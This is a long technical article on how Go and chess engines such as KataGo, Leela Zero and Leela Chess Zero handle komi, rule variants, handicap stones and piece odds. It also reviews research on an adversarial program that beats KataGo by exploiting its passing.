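In misère Go, the higher score loses. Any design that predicts margins can be adapted to this objective by swapping wins and losses, but the swapped values would be unreliable for the same reason as in misère Hex. The Lc0 project returned to training for its own change of objective, running one experiment, T71.5, entirely on Armageddon games.

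SAI's policy head learns from games at many komi values, but the komi is not among the network's inputs, so the policy head must give the same move probabilities whether Black needs one point or twenty. Morandin and colleagues considered adding the komi as an input. They thought it might help the policy adapt but could make α and β unreliable, because a network given the komi can produce the right win rate from infinitely many pairs of α and β.

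## KataGo: rules and komi as inputs

KataGo's network, unlike SAI's, receives the komi as an input, along with the rules of the game. David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street modelled the program on AlphaZero, but it varies the komi and the rules between training games. KataGo is a working version of the network in the worked example that took komi as an input, which was the only one of the three to rate the gamble correctly at komi 9.5.

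Wu's main training run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors. With equal search, the final network won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, which was trained with about 50 times as much computation.

### How komi reaches the evaluation

The network takes as input eighteen grids of zeros and ones that describe the board, including where each player's stones are and which moves the ko rule forbids. It also takes ten numbers that describe the game as a whole.

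| Numbers | What they encode |
|---|---|
| 5 | Whether each of the last five moves was a pass |
| 1 | Komi divided by 15, from the point of view of the player to move |
| 2 | Ko rule (simple, positional superko or situational superko) |
| 1 | Whether suicide is legal |
| 1 | Parity of komi and board size |

At komi 7.5, the komi input is 0.5 when White is to move and −0.5 when Black is.

The first layer combines the two kinds. Filters covering 5 × 5 points run over the grids and produce a set of channels, 96 in the smallest network Wu trained and 256 in the largest. A separate set of weights W turns the ten numbers g₁ to g₁₀ into one bias per channel, so channel *k* at point *p* has the value

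h(k, p) = (filter output for k at p) + Σ W(k, j) · gⱼ

The sum doesn't depend on *p*. A change of komi therefore shifts a channel by the same amount at every point of the board.

This shift matters because later layers set negative values to zero. Suppose one channel detects weaknesses that White can attack at some risk, the filter gives 0.3 at such a point, and the weight for komi is −1. With White to move at komi 7.5, the value is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which becomes zero, so the weakness has no further effect. At komi 0.5, the value is about 0.27, and the next layers can use it. A single number can therefore switch a pattern on or off across the whole board, although real channels are unlikely to be this tidy and the example leaves out a normalisation step.

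Each later block of layers adds its output to its input, so information about komi stays available deeper in the network. Two or three of the blocks also calculate the mean and maximum of some channels over the whole board and use the results as biases for other channels. This lets the rating of a move in one corner depend on the territory in the other three. Wu points out that strong players prefer simple moves when winning and complicated ones when losing, and a network can't do this if it only has information about one corner.

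The value head has to compare the lead on the board with the komi. Its pooling step computes the mean of each channel, the mean times (b − 14), and the mean times (b − 14)², apart from some constants, where b is the board's width. Since b² = (b − 14)² + 28(b − 14) + 196, a weighted sum of the three gives the mean times the number of points. If a channel estimates the owner of each point, with 1 for the player to move and −1 for the opponent, this sum is the expected lead, and the komi only has to be added or subtracted. The policy head also has a pooling step, so KataGo's move probabilities can change with the komi too.

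Under area scoring on a 19 × 19 board, Black's lead before komi is nearly always odd. Komi 5.5 and 6.5 therefore nearly always produce the same winner, while 7.5 changes the result when Black leads by 7. Each of these steps changes the komi input by only 0.067. Wu considers parity very hard for a network to learn by itself, so he supplies it as a separate input.

### What changes from game to game

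The network can learn to use these inputs only if they vary in training. Leela Zero, for example, trained at a fixed komi of 7.5, so a komi input would always have had the same size, and the network could not have learned the effect of a different komi.

For most games, KataGo draws the komi from a normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 1, cut off at three standard deviations, and rounds it to a whole or half point. In 5% of games the standard deviation is 10, so the komi can range from −23 to 37. About one game in six has a komi of 7.5, but only about one in 1,300 has a komi of 0. A run of 4.2 million games therefore includes roughly 3,300 with a komi of 0, at most half of them on the full-sized board.

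The program chooses between positional and situational superko with equal probability, and does the same for whether suicide is allowed. It also varies the board size from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19.

Another 5% of games are handicap games, in which Black gets extra moves at the start, up to three on a 19 × 19 board. In 90% of these, KataGo adjusts the komi to cancel Black's predicted advantage, so that the network learns about handicap positions from close games. In the remaining 10%, or 0.5% of all games, Black keeps the advantage.

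In a further 5% of games, KataGo picks three to ten random moves at some point in the opening, plays the one that the network rates best, and adjusts the komi to make the position fair. SAI branches its games in a similar way, but from positions throughout a game, while KataGo branches after about nine moves on average on a full-sized board.

Wu writes that all this variety "very likely" has only a limited effect on strength and learning efficiency. He tested six parts of his method by training for about two days without each one, but he didn't include a similar run with fixed komi and rules, which would have helped considerably to measure the effect. The result against ELF shows that any loss was not prohibitive, but KataGo's other improvements could have hidden a sizeable one.

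The test that decides which networks to keep also doesn't cover unusual komi. A new network replaces the current one in self-play only if it wins at least 100 of 200 games against it. These games vary the rules and the board size, but they always use a komi of 7.5 and no handicaps, so a network that had become worse at komi 0 could still pass.

### Predicting the score and the owner of each point

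KataGo never resigns in training, so every game yields a final score and an owner for each point on the board. The network learns to predict both, along with the winner. To save time, the program searches less and records fewer positions once the losing side's chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns.

The score output gives a probability for each of 842 possible final score differences, from −420.5 to 420.5, with komi included. Training applies two penalties to this output. The first depends only on the probability given to the actual score, and the second compares cumulative probabilities, so it grows with the distance from the actual score. If Black wins by 8.5 points, a network that puts all its probability on 7.5 gets the same first penalty as one that puts it all on −30.5. The second penalty, before weighting, is 1 for the 7.5 prediction and 39 for the −30.5 prediction.

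After about two days of training without these extra targets, the network was 190 Elo weaker than the full version, and it had needed 1.65 times as much training as the full version to reach that level. None of the other five removals weakened the network as much. Wu's explanation is that the result alone doesn't show which part of the board caused the loss, whereas the ownership target shows where the prediction was wrong.

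The test games used a komi of 7.5, so the factor of 1.65 measures faster learning of ordinary Go, not better adaptation to new komi values.

Training KataGo directly on the score also avoids the difficulty that Morandin and colleagues expected from giving SAI the komi as an input. KataGo's score estimate has its own training target, so it doesn't have to be derived from the win rate.

### The score bonus

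KataGo's search doesn't maximise the chance of winning alone. If *x* is the final score difference, its utility is the sum of two parts:

u_win(x) = 1 for a win and −1 for a loss

u_score(x) = c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here b is again the width of the board, and c sets the importance of the score. Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days of the main run and to 0.4 after that. At the start of every search, the program sets x₀ to the network's predicted mean score for the current position.

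With c at 0.4 and x₀ fixed at 0, a player certain to win by about 60 points on a 19 × 19 board would gain only 0.0012 in utility from one more point, because the arctangent is nearly flat that far out. With x₀ re-centred at 60, the same point adds 0.0134, which is about eleven times as much and equivalent to a gain of 0.67 percentage points in the chance of winning. Re-centring has the same effect for a player who is 60 points behind, so the search can still distinguish better moves from worse ones early in a handicap game.

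The curve also discourages taking much risk for a small chance of a huge win. A gain of 100 points adds 0.35, about a quarter of what it would add if every point counted as much as the first.

The final score is uncertain during the search, so the program averages the bonus over a normal distribution. Two network outputs, trained to match the network's full score distribution, give the mean and standard deviation. A precomputed table speeds up the calculation.

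According to Wu's paper, KataGo uses its score estimate during games, while its ownership map and its prediction of the opponent's reply only speed up training. Secondary accounts sometimes miss this distinction. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), for example, write in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo's additional outputs only speed up training. Wu later confirmed the score estimate's role in a forum thread, *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, where he said he would keep the existing score value in the utility calculation even if the program displayed a different number to users.

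KataGo combines two of the remedies by taking the komi and rules as inputs and using a score bonus to re-weight an output. The forecasts used to calculate the bonus should be fairly reliable for this purpose, because both sides were already playing for the bonus in the training games.

### White at zero komi

Early users noticed that KataGo's score estimate could shift by more than the change in komi. In the forum thread *What about the komi discussion, now that KataGo is coming*, a user called Yakago reported that KataGo put White 1.2 points ahead on an empty board at komi 7.5 under Chinese rules, a form of area scoring. Removing komi takes 7.5 points from White, so Black should then have been ahead by 6.3. When another user, bernds, tried it, KataGo put Black ahead by 9.1.

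A third user, gennan, suggested that White plays differently at zero komi. With no komi to offset Black's advantage from moving first, White can't win by playing solidly and has to take risks. If Black answers them well, White loses by more than 6.3 points on average.

This is the second part of the correction for a new komi, the part that comes from changed play. A network that had only learned to predict scores at komi 7.5 would have given 6.3, because it could only rescore its old games. KataGo's estimate is 2.8 points higher, which makes sense if it learned from games in which White took those risks.

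The explanation is plausible but untested. Games at zero komi are rare in KataGo's training, so the network may simply be less accurate there, and each user reported only one number. Having KataGo play a few thousand games against itself at zero komi would show whether the average margin is close to 9.1.

The example also shows that "Black is ahead by 9.1 points" can be misleading. The 9.1 is an average final score, but Go players usually use "lead" to mean the komi that would make the game fair. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu proposed a new training target for the difference between the current position and an even one. He expected it to reduce self-play efficiency by several percent.

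### From one network, many win conditions

In *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*, Wu (lightvector on Go forums) later used a single 40-block network to search the opening position under many combinations of komi, board size and scoring rule. The table gives some of the resulting win rates for Black, which show in more detail what a network can learn from the komi input.

| Board and scoring | Komi 5.5 | Komi 6 | Komi 6.5 | Komi 7 | Komi 7.5 |
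|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9, Japanese | 70% | 48% | 26% | 17% | 13% |
| 9 × 9, Chinese | 69% | 69% | 70% | 41% | 13% |
| 19 × 19, Japanese | 56% | 52% | 49% | 45% | 42% |
| 19 × 19, Chinese | 55% | 56% | 56% | 49% | 41% |

Under Chinese rules, the win rate barely changes between komi 5.5 and 6.5, as expected from parity. Under Japanese rules, which count territory, every half point of komi affects the win rate. Half a point also has a much larger effect on the small board, where there are fewer moves left to win it back.

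On a 7 × 7 board with Chinese rules, Black's win rate is 99% at komi 8.5, 50% at 9 and 2% at 9.5. With the same weights, the win rate thus falls abruptly as komi rises on this board and gradually on another. Wu considers 9 points a decent guess for Black's lead under perfect play on 7 × 7, although a proof is far from feasible.

Two of the win rates also contradict each other. On the 8 × 8 board with Chinese rules, Black's win rate is 79% at komi 8 but 85% at komi 9.5. A higher komi can never help Black, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. On SAI's curve, the win rate always falls as komi rises if β is positive, but KataGo's design doesn't guarantee this. Wu warns that the values for small boards keep changing as the search goes deeper, and that he often stopped the search at an arbitrary point.

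He thinks the win rates fairly directly reflect self-play results, with less data at more extreme komi. His intuition is that the network shares more than 95% of its knowledge between board sizes from 13 × 13 upwards. As support, he notes that the win rates change regularly from one large board to the next, even though KataGo played about ten times as many games on 19 × 19 as on any other size.

### Territory scoring without an argument

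The network in Wu's paper trained only under area scoring. Territory scoring is harder to automate because human players agree at the end on which stones are dead, and a program playing itself has no other player to agree with. Capturing the dead stones to prove they are dead would reduce the capturing player's territory.

KataGo version 1.3 and later solve this by continuing the game after the players pass, in two cleanup phases. The first changes only the ko rules, so that ko threats elsewhere on the board can't rescue a dead group. The second also gives players a point for each move they make, so they can remove dead stones without losing points. According to the rules documentation, introducing both changes at once could lead to strange contests in which players use ko threats to avoid passing second, because whoever passes first also moves first in the cleanup.

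The documentation describes an equivalent way to count territory scores for training. It adds up the ownership of every point, as in area scoring, and subtracts one for each move a player made before the second cleanup phase. A network can therefore predict territory scores with the same kind of ownership map it uses for area scoring.

Two more settings came with these rules. The tax rule can leave the score unchanged, give no points for empty points in a seki (a standoff in which neither side can attack without losing its own stones), or withhold those points and also deduct two points for each separate living area. The button gives half a point to whoever passes first, which adds some of the finer gradations of territory scoring to area scoring.

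Wang and colleagues report that KataGo varied komi and the scoring, ko, suicide, tax and button rules during training and supplied them to the network as inputs. Area scoring has 36 combinations of these rules (three ko rules, two suicide rules, three tax rules, and the button on or off). Territory scoring has 18 because KataGo doesn't support the button there. Training a separate network for each combination, as in the chess-variant study, would take 54 networks even with komi fixed.

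### Unequal players

Another input describes the players' relative strength instead of the rules. Predictions learned from games between equals are inaccurate for handicap games, as were the 41-output Go network's predictions for human games at komi 0.5. Lc0 corrects for unequal strength with a formula, but KataGo's network learns its effect from games.

Wu describes the method in *KataGo new run*, another forum thread. In some training games, one side still plays as well as it can but is weaker only because it gets fewer simulations per move. When KataGo later plays White in a handicap game, both sides keep their full search, but an input marks White as the stronger player and Black as the weaker one. The network can then favour the moves that worked against weaker opponents in training.

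How well this works against people is less clear. A program running fewer simulations overlooks deep tactics, while a human beginner may also misjudge simple positions. Wu asked other players in the thread how useful they found the new style.

A separate network, released in July 2024, was trained on human games. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, it predicts the moves of players of different ranks and historical periods, and users can also set it to predict how people play in handicap games.

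### When the code behind an input changes

The correction to the Japanese-style rules at the start of 2021 shows a limit of this approach. It concerned double ko death, where a group next to two kos is dead because whenever its owner captures in one, the opponent can capture in the other.

The network has an input for territory scoring, but it learned what that input means entirely from the code that scored its training games. When the developers changed that code, the input kept its old value, so an old network gives the same evaluation in the new program as it did before. KataGo's documentation warns about old networks for this reason. An input helps the network distinguish between rules that varied in training, but it carries no information about a later correction to one of those rules.

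The problem also arises when someone deliberately gives an input a new meaning. In kill-all Go, Black starts with a large advantage, for example 17 to 20 stones, and has to keep the entire board, while White wins by making a single living group. This is equivalent to a komi near 360 in ordinary Go. KataGo's network receives komi divided by 15, so its input would be about 24. In training, that input rarely went above 2.5 (a komi of 37), so the standard network would be operating far outside the range it was trained on.

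The developer hzyhhzy fine-tuned a KataGo network for kill-all Go in a modified program. According to KataGo's page, the network should also work in the normal program, but only if the user sets komi to 20, because this happens to produce the input value the network was trained on. Even then, lines that involve passes get the wrong score.

### The pass-based attack

A network can also fail under rules it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It learned by playing a series of fixed KataGo networks, from one about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training to the strongest, and it could query each for its move probabilities. Using 600 simulations per move, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. The attack took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's own training. Amateurs could still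 beat the attacker easily.

The trick depends on Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone left on the board at the end of the game as alive. The attacker secures a small corner and leaves scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo surrounds. Those stones would die if play continued, but KataGo passes and the attacker passes too, which ends the game. The empty points around the attacker's scattered stones border both colours, so they belong to nobody. The corner contains no KataGo stones, so it counts in full and the attacker wins.

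The matches used slightly modified Tromp-Taylor rules with a komi of 6.5. These rules remove stones from an area only if the area's owner could keep it while passing on every turn. When KataGo passed, its large area didn't meet this standard.

Some people argued that the attack exploits a technicality, because KataGo had played as a sensible human would. A human opponent would concede that the scattered stones were dead, and KataGo would win by a wide margin. KataGo also has optional settings that encourage early passes against people.

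Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned those settings off, and that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and that its inputs described correctly. These rules were the most common combination in the training data. Wu estimated their share at a few percent, or 10% or even 20% when ignoring differences that don't matter here, such as the exact ko rule.

Wang and colleagues are right about which rules applied, but it is harder to say why the network passed. It may have played as it would under territory scoring, where an early pass is often correct because filling in one's own area loses points and the cleanup phases deal with dead stones. If so, the scoring input had too little influence on the policy head. Alternatively, the positions may have been so unlike anything in self-play that the network would have misjudged them under any rules. One could test this by switching the input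 from area to territory scoring in the positions where KataGo passed and comparing the probability of a pass. If it hardly changed, the first explanation would look more likely.

Search largely removes the problem. If KataGo passes and the attacker passes in reply, the game ends and the scoring code returns an exact loss, which a search can find by looking only two moves ahead. With eight simulations per move, KataGo still lost 88% of games to a version of the attacker that simulated KataGo's whole search, but only 15% to the version used in training, which used less compute.

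Wang and colleagues also tried a fix in code that prohibits KataGo from passing while it still has a legal move outside the territory it is certain to keep. The modified program was slightly weaker than the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 simulations per move. The prohibition also created a new weakness in seki, where the right move is often to pass but the modified program had to play and lose its stones. In one such position, the original went on to win by 8.5 points, while the modified version would lose by 25.5.

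A second attacker, trained against the modified program, won by capturing large ring-shaped groups, exploiting a weakness unrelated to scoring rules. It also beat the original program, winning 72% of games even when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move.

### Specialised networks and the project today

KataGo's main network covers every board from 7 × 7 to 19 × 19, but the project recommends a different network for 9 × 9. In early 2023, the developers began computing books of 9 × 9 openings and found that the main network wasn't accurate enough. They fine-tuned a copy on 9 × 9 positions for about three months, using a few home graphics cards. According to KataGo's page on the opening books, the fine-tuned network was far stronger on 9 × 9.

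Fine-tuning took little compute because the network already played well and small boards need less computation. Games on them are shorter, and the same number of simulations reaches further ahead. The drawback is forgetting, and the developers warn that the 9 × 9 network can no longer evaluate other board sizes accurately, although its training started from a network that could.

The 9 × 9 network is specialised for board size but not for scoring. It produced one book for Tromp-Taylor rules at komi 7 and another for Japanese-like rules at komi 6. This suggests that one network can handle both kinds of scoring well, even when its developers want the greatest possible accuracy. The specialised network is better on 9 × 9, but its extra training alone may explain this, so the improvement doesn't show how much accuracy a network loses by learning many board sizes.

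The main network has no training games on boards larger than 19 × 19. A contributor called Friday9i fine-tuned a network for larger boards and released it in May 2025. According to the project's page, this network should be many hundreds of Elo stronger than the official networks on boards with sides in the high 20s, and should beat them in practically every game on boards in the 30s, because the official networks start to play nonsensical moves there.

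Training a separate network for a single position can be worthwhile even when the rules and goal stay the same. None of the strong programs could solve Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, an eighteenth-century Japanese collection. Wu explains in Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* that KataGo trained on this problem alone for a week, starting from its strongest network and using 28 GPUs. The network found several important new moves, and Friday9i later trained a larger one on the problem for close to a year.

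KataGo is still being developed, and volunteers supply the computation for its main training run. Version 1.16.0, released in April 2025, changed how training data is generated, and special builds of it support boards up to 50 × 50. In June 2025, the developers fixed a numerical problem that could crash the program on large boards or at extreme komi. They extended the 9 × 9 opening books by about 70% in February 2026. When version 1.16.5 came out in May 2026, they still referred users to special networks for 9 × 9 and for boards larger than 19 × 19. By August 2026, the Go teaching program KaTrain included version 1.18.1.

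## Engines in use: untrained komi, handicap stones and piece odds

Users of Go and chess engines often set up games that the network never trained on by changing the komi, placing handicap stones or removing a piece. The engine then plays with its existing weights. Evidence about the results comes from forum posts, news stories and exhibition matches, mostly without controls. But the engines are far stronger than the small networks in the Hex experiments, and many of the opponents were people.

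Handicap stones and piece odds change the starting position *s* in the formula for a position's value, Σ P(m | s, π, μ) · u(m). An unusually weak opponent changes one of the policies, π or μ. Komi changes u, the worth of each result. Practical games often change several of these together, which makes it hard to tell why an engine plays them badly. Among the programs in the table, GNU Go is an older program of about 5 kyu, a middling amateur rank, and HanDol is a Korean program made by the company NHN.

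| Case | Starting position | Players | Win condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero analyses an old game without komi | Standard | Equal | Changed |
| Leela Zero gives GNU Go nine stones at komi 0.5 | Changed | Very unequal | Changed |
| HanDol gives Lee Sedol two stones at komi 7.5 | Changed | Unequal | Unchanged |
| Leela Chess Zero plays a grandmaster without one of its knights | Changed | Unequal | Unchanged |

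### Leela Zero at a komi it never trained on

Leela Zero played all its training games at komi 7.5. It has two input planes for the colour to play, while AlphaGo Zero has one. One plane is all ones if the player to move receives komi, and the other is all ones if that player gives it. Since komi is the only difference between the colours once the stones are on the board, the planes could equally be labelled "White to move" and "Black to move".

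In 2018, a programmer known on GitHub as alreadydone released a modified version that could play at other komi values by putting fractions into the two planes. Let the first plane hold x and the second 1 − x, and let k be the komi from the point of view of the player to move. Training covered only x = 1, where k is 7.5, and x = 0, where k is −7.5. A straight line between these points gives

k = 7.5 · x − 7.5 · (1 − x) = 7.5 · (2x − 1), so x = 1/2 + k/15

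With zero komi, both planes hold 0.5. With a komi of 0.5, the first plane holds 0.533 when White is to move and 0.467 when Black is to move.

Nothing in training made the network follow this line. Its first layer does, because it only multiplies the inputs by weights and adds them up, so halfway inputs give halfway sums. But the network then sets negative values to zero, and from there on the middle can differ from both ends. Take d = 2x − 1, which is 1 or −1 in training, and suppose later layers compute

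1 − max(0, d) − max(0, −d)

This term is 0 at both trained values and 1 halfway between them. A network could contain many such terms and still be perfectly accurate at komi 7.5, because they would have no effect there.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, recalls that many of Leela Zero's networks nevertheless gave tolerable results for fractions. The smaller networks tended to behave well, while some of the later, larger ones gave complete nonsense, though he is going from memory, not measurements. He suggests that larger networks have more freedom to fit the two trained values in ways that don't extend to the values between them, or that their internal values differ more between the two ends. He calls this explanation a total guess.

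One use for the modified version was analysing nineteenth-century games, which were played without komi. In the forum thread *Experimental LeelaZero*, Uberdude (2018) tried it on the "ear-reddening" game of 1846, named after a move near the centre by Honinbo Shusaku that supposedly made his opponent's ears turn red. At zero komi, the network gave Shusaku, who played Black, a 60% chance of winning at the start. At the famous move, its top choice was a quiet move near the edge, rated at 57%, and the search tried Shusaku's move only once. After he played it, Black's estimated chance of winning was 51.8%.

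The 60% correctly favors Black but looks low. KataGo's later network gives Black about 55% at komi 5.5, and lowering komi further should help Black more. Leela Zero may have underestimated the effect of removing komi, or it may have been a weaker player, for whom a few points matter less. Its evaluation of the ear-reddening move is a little more reliable than the 60%, because an error in accounting for komi would affect both moves and partly cancel out. The Leela Zero results come from one user's analysis of one game with one network.

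The handicap reports in the same thread are weaker evidence. One user wrote that the program had just beaten a top professional who took four stones. Uberdude looked for the game in the usual places and didn't find it. A month later, another user linked to a handicap game by an account called LeelaZeroT, which he understood to be running the variable-komi version. He said he had trouble finding any move that a 10-kyu player could not have made. The game record was public, but nobody in the thread established which program and settings the account had used.

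### When every move wins or every move loses

Go programs played handicap games badly long before they had value networks. Baudiš's master's thesis, *MCTS with Information Sharing* (2011), describes the problem in Pachi, which evaluated positions with random rollouts. When Pachi was far behind, it tended to choose the move for which the rollouts were most inaccurate, and a competent opponent could easily refute it. When it was far ahead, it made pointless moves and got into risky fights, because nearly all of its rollouts were wins whichever move it chose.

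SAI's win-rate curve shows how severe this is. If one move is worth Δ points more than another and the chance of winning is *p*, the two win rates differ by roughly β · Δ · p(1 − p). A win rate estimated from *n* rollouts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing the difference by the error gives

β · Δ · √(n · p(1 − p))

The factor √(p(1 − p)) is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.1 at p = 0.01. A program with a 1% chance of winning therefore needs about 25 times as many rollouts as one with a 50% chance to detect the same difference between two moves.

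AlphaZero-style programs have no rollout noise, but small errors in their value heads can still hide a tiny difference in winning chances. The search formula also barely responds to such a difference. Suppose move A has a policy probability of 0.4 and a winning chance of 0.1%, while move B has a probability of 0.1 and a winning chance of 0.2%. On the scale from −1 to +1, their values are −0.998 and −0.996. If the other moves are as bad as A, the exploration constant c is 1 and each move's average value stays fixed, a search of 800 simulations gives A about 320 visits and B about 85. The program plays A, in effect following the policy head, although B would double its chances. Jane Street noted in a 2019 post on KataGo that such programs, when far behind and without a second signal such as the score, "lose any idea of how to play".

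The traditional solution is dynamic komi, an imaginary komi that makes a handicap game look closer than it is. CGI also used it. In the example, a bonus that raises A's chance of winning to 50% raises B's to 67% on SAI's curve. The values are then 0 and 0.33, and B receives about 725 of the 800 visits.

According to Baudiš, players in the computer Go community, especially those who didn't write programs themselves, had long suggested this, but programmers were sceptical because it deliberately makes the evaluations wrong. A few programs used it anyway, including Many Faces of Go and Hiroshi Yamashita's Aya, and a follow-up note by Althöfer also discusses dynamic komi that people operated by hand. Baudiš tested several versions in Pachi. The simplest depends only on the number of handicap stones and the move number:

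imaginary komi = 7 · (handicap stones) · (1 − move number/200)

With six stones, the compensation starts at 42 points, falls to 21 by move 100 and reaches zero at move 200. Baudiš estimates that an extra stone is worth about 14 points, so full compensation would be higher, but partial compensation worked best.

A more flexible version adjusts the komi during the search. Pachi divided its thinking time for each move into slices and checked its win rate after each one. If the win rate was above 50%, it raised the imaginary komi against itself by one point, and if it was below 45%, it lowered the komi by one. Near the end of a game, a single point can move the win rate across this whole band, so once a penalty had pushed the win rate below 45%, Pachi never used a penalty that large again. It could also give itself up to 30 imaginary points when it was losing, but stopped doing so when the game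 was about 95% complete, because otherwise it would never have resigned lost games.

Both versions helped when Pachi took handicap stones against GNU Go, but only the flexible one helped when Pachi gave them. The flexible version also made Pachi somewhat stronger in even games against ordinary Pachi, winning 54.2% of games at 3.6 minutes per game and 59.4% at 20 minutes. In even games against GNU Go, the gain was too small to be statistically significant.

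Changing the komi halfway through a search leaves averages in the tree that mix results under different win conditions. Pachi's play still improved, and Baudiš concluded that search trees tolerate such shifts well. Pachi changed the komi by only one point at a time, so the old results were never far out of date. This is weak evidence about a sudden change of 40 points, and weaker evidence about a misère rule.

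Pachi could score its rollouts at any komi, but a network that outputs a single win rate and takes no komi input has no such setting to adjust. Leela Zero's fractional planes made an adjustment possible, and by 2019 a version called LZ Dynamic Komi was available. In *Handicap go with LZ variable komi*, Vargo had this version give GNU Go nine stones at a real komi of 0.5. LZ won seven of ten games at 1,600 visits per move and seven of ten at 6,400.

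These matches are better documented than most forum results because Vargo posted the settings and the game records. Between the two matches, he abandoned a run in which one game was given four different scores, from White winning by 9.5 points to Black winning by 15.5. GNU Go had been counting by Japanese rules, and another program had mistaken a living group for a dead one.

But 14 wins in 20 games are compatible with a true winning rate anywhere from just under 50% to nearly 90%, and Vargo didn't play the same match with ordinary Leela Zero. It is also unclear how much of the handicap the program offset. Nine stones give Black a lead of nearly 120 points, by Baudiš's estimate of a stone's value. To offset that lead fully, the input x would have to be about 8.4 when White is to move, but x stayed between 0 and 1 during training.

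Dynamic komi also does not fix the cause of the problem. A strong player can win a nine-stone game because the weaker player will make mistakes, so the engine's forecast of the opponent's moves needs correcting. Dynamic komi changes the utilities instead. The imaginary points roughly allow for future mistakes, but they reward a move that gains five points and a move that sets a five-point trap equally, even if the opponent is very likely to fall into the trap. In addition to its score bonus, KataGo trains on handicap games and takes relative strength as an input, which account for the opponent's strength more directly.

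### HanDol against Lee Sedol

Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in late 2019 and played three final games against the AI HanDol that December. According to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol drops to AI player in final career match* (2020), he won the first with two handicap stones, lost the second without a handicap, and lost the third, again with two stones. The moves and results are certain because the games were public and the first was on national television.

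Yeo, who reported on the first game for the Korean news site My Daily, adds that Lee gave a komi of 7.5 points instead of the half point usual in handicap games, so only the starting position differed from an even game. Despite its name, the two-stone handicap gave Black only one extra move.

HanDol resigned after 92 moves. According to Yeo, its estimated chance of winning had risen to 30% at one point, and one of Lee's large groups was in danger. Then Lee's 78th move trapped three white stones, and HanDol replied as if it had missed a ladder, a forced chase across the board that beginners learn to read. Lee attributed its collapse to something like a bug. Kim (2019), in *Lee Se-dol beats Korean-made AI in 1st round*, also reports that commentators saw some unusual mistakes by the program and thought Lee's unusually defensive strategy had worked.

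A tactical blind spot explains this better than saturation does. At 30%, p(1 − p) is 0.21, close to its maximum of 0.25, so a program should still be able to tell a good move from a disastrous one. Users in the forum thread *Lee Sedol v HanDol* (2019) describe a similar error in the third game, where HanDol misjudged a group as dead in the first corner fight and missed Lee's way out. HanDol then caught up gradually and was about even by move 100. Lee resigned after 181 moves.

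The handicap may still have contributed, because White has to start fights to catch up, and blind spots do the most damage in fights. But a network can misread a ladder in an even game too, and two handicap games are far too few to show that HanDol misread ladders more often with handicap stones on the board. It is unclear from the press coverage how NHN had prepared the program for handicap games. The loss could therefore show either that a network trained only from the empty board failed in a new situation, or that training with handicap stones had not been enough. After losing the third game, Lee said he found it hard to accept that HanDol was really strong at handicap Go.

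### Why a perfect opponent is the wrong assumption

In chess played at piece odds, the goal is still checkmate, so a program can't add imaginary points to its score to make the game look even. An engine that starts without a knight is close to lost against an equally strong opponent, so its self-play estimates saturate, as they do in handicap Go. Those estimates also assume that the engine is playing against itself, when its actual opponent is a human.

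*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on the chess site Lichess, compares an engine that assumes the best replies with a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each option a third of the time. That player can't be exploited, but wins only a third of the rounds against someone who always picks rock, when picking paper would win them all. The engine is also safe, but gives up chances to take advantage of an opponent's weaknesses.

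Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped tune Leela's odds play, ranks moves that lose against perfect play by the result one can expect in practice (Kaufman 2024, in the computer chess forum discussion *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*). In his example, Black can either give up a rook or make a king move that allows a brilliant sacrifice leading to checkmate. Both moves lose against perfect play, and an engine that tries to delay checkmate would give up the rook. Against a person, the king move is clearly better, because winning with an extra rook is easy, while even a grandmaster may miss the sacrifice.

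### From contempt to odds networks

LeelaKnightOdds, the Leela Chess Zero project's program that plays anyone on Lichess without one of its knights, started in November 2023 with an ordinary network that had not been trained on odds games. It relied on the contempt settings to compensate. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023), the settings were based on assumed ratings of 3300 for Leela and 2800 for the human. The project expected the program to perform at about 2600 in games of five minutes plus three seconds per move.

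In early 2024, Sadler (2024) reported that the network had scored 505 points from 551 blitz games and 57 from 61 rapid games without the knight on b1, for a performance rating of 2818 across all speeds. These results show that changing the assumed opponent can let an ordinary network play well from a starting position it never trained on. However, these were casual games against opponents with an average rating of 2389, so they don't show how the network would do against grandmasters who had prepared.

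This stopped working with more pieces missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), play got worse quickly as the odds grew, especially without bishops. The network seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected pawn weaknesses that a bishop would normally cover. The best contempt settings hardly changed as the odds grew, which suggests the assumed opponent wasn't the main problem. More likely, the value head misjudged positions unlike any it had trained on.

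Shogi players also give odds by leaving out pieces. For a network trained only on normal games, these positions should differ even more from the training data than chess odds positions do. A captured shogi piece changes sides and can return to the board, so all 40 pieces stay on the board or in a player's hand until the end. Normal chess games produce many positions with a missing knight, but a shogi game from the standard start never produces one with a missing rook.

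In 2024 the chess project turned to fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training on knight-odds games between the existing program, with contempt enabled, and an engine that imitated strong human play. The results of these games reflect how a much stronger player fares without a knight against a fallible opponent, so a value head trained on them no longer needs a formula to adjust its estimates for the opponent.

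Kolby Mcgowan, who generated games for queen, rook and two-knight odds, says in the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (2025) that the project used about 100,000 games at first and later more than 400,000. Both figures are small compared with the 44 million games in AlphaZero's chess run.

The Leela Chess Zero project reports that the new network plays better at larger odds and needs to search fewer positions per move to find reasonable moves. This makes sense if the policy head has also learned to suggest moves that work against people, so that the search no longer has to discover them.

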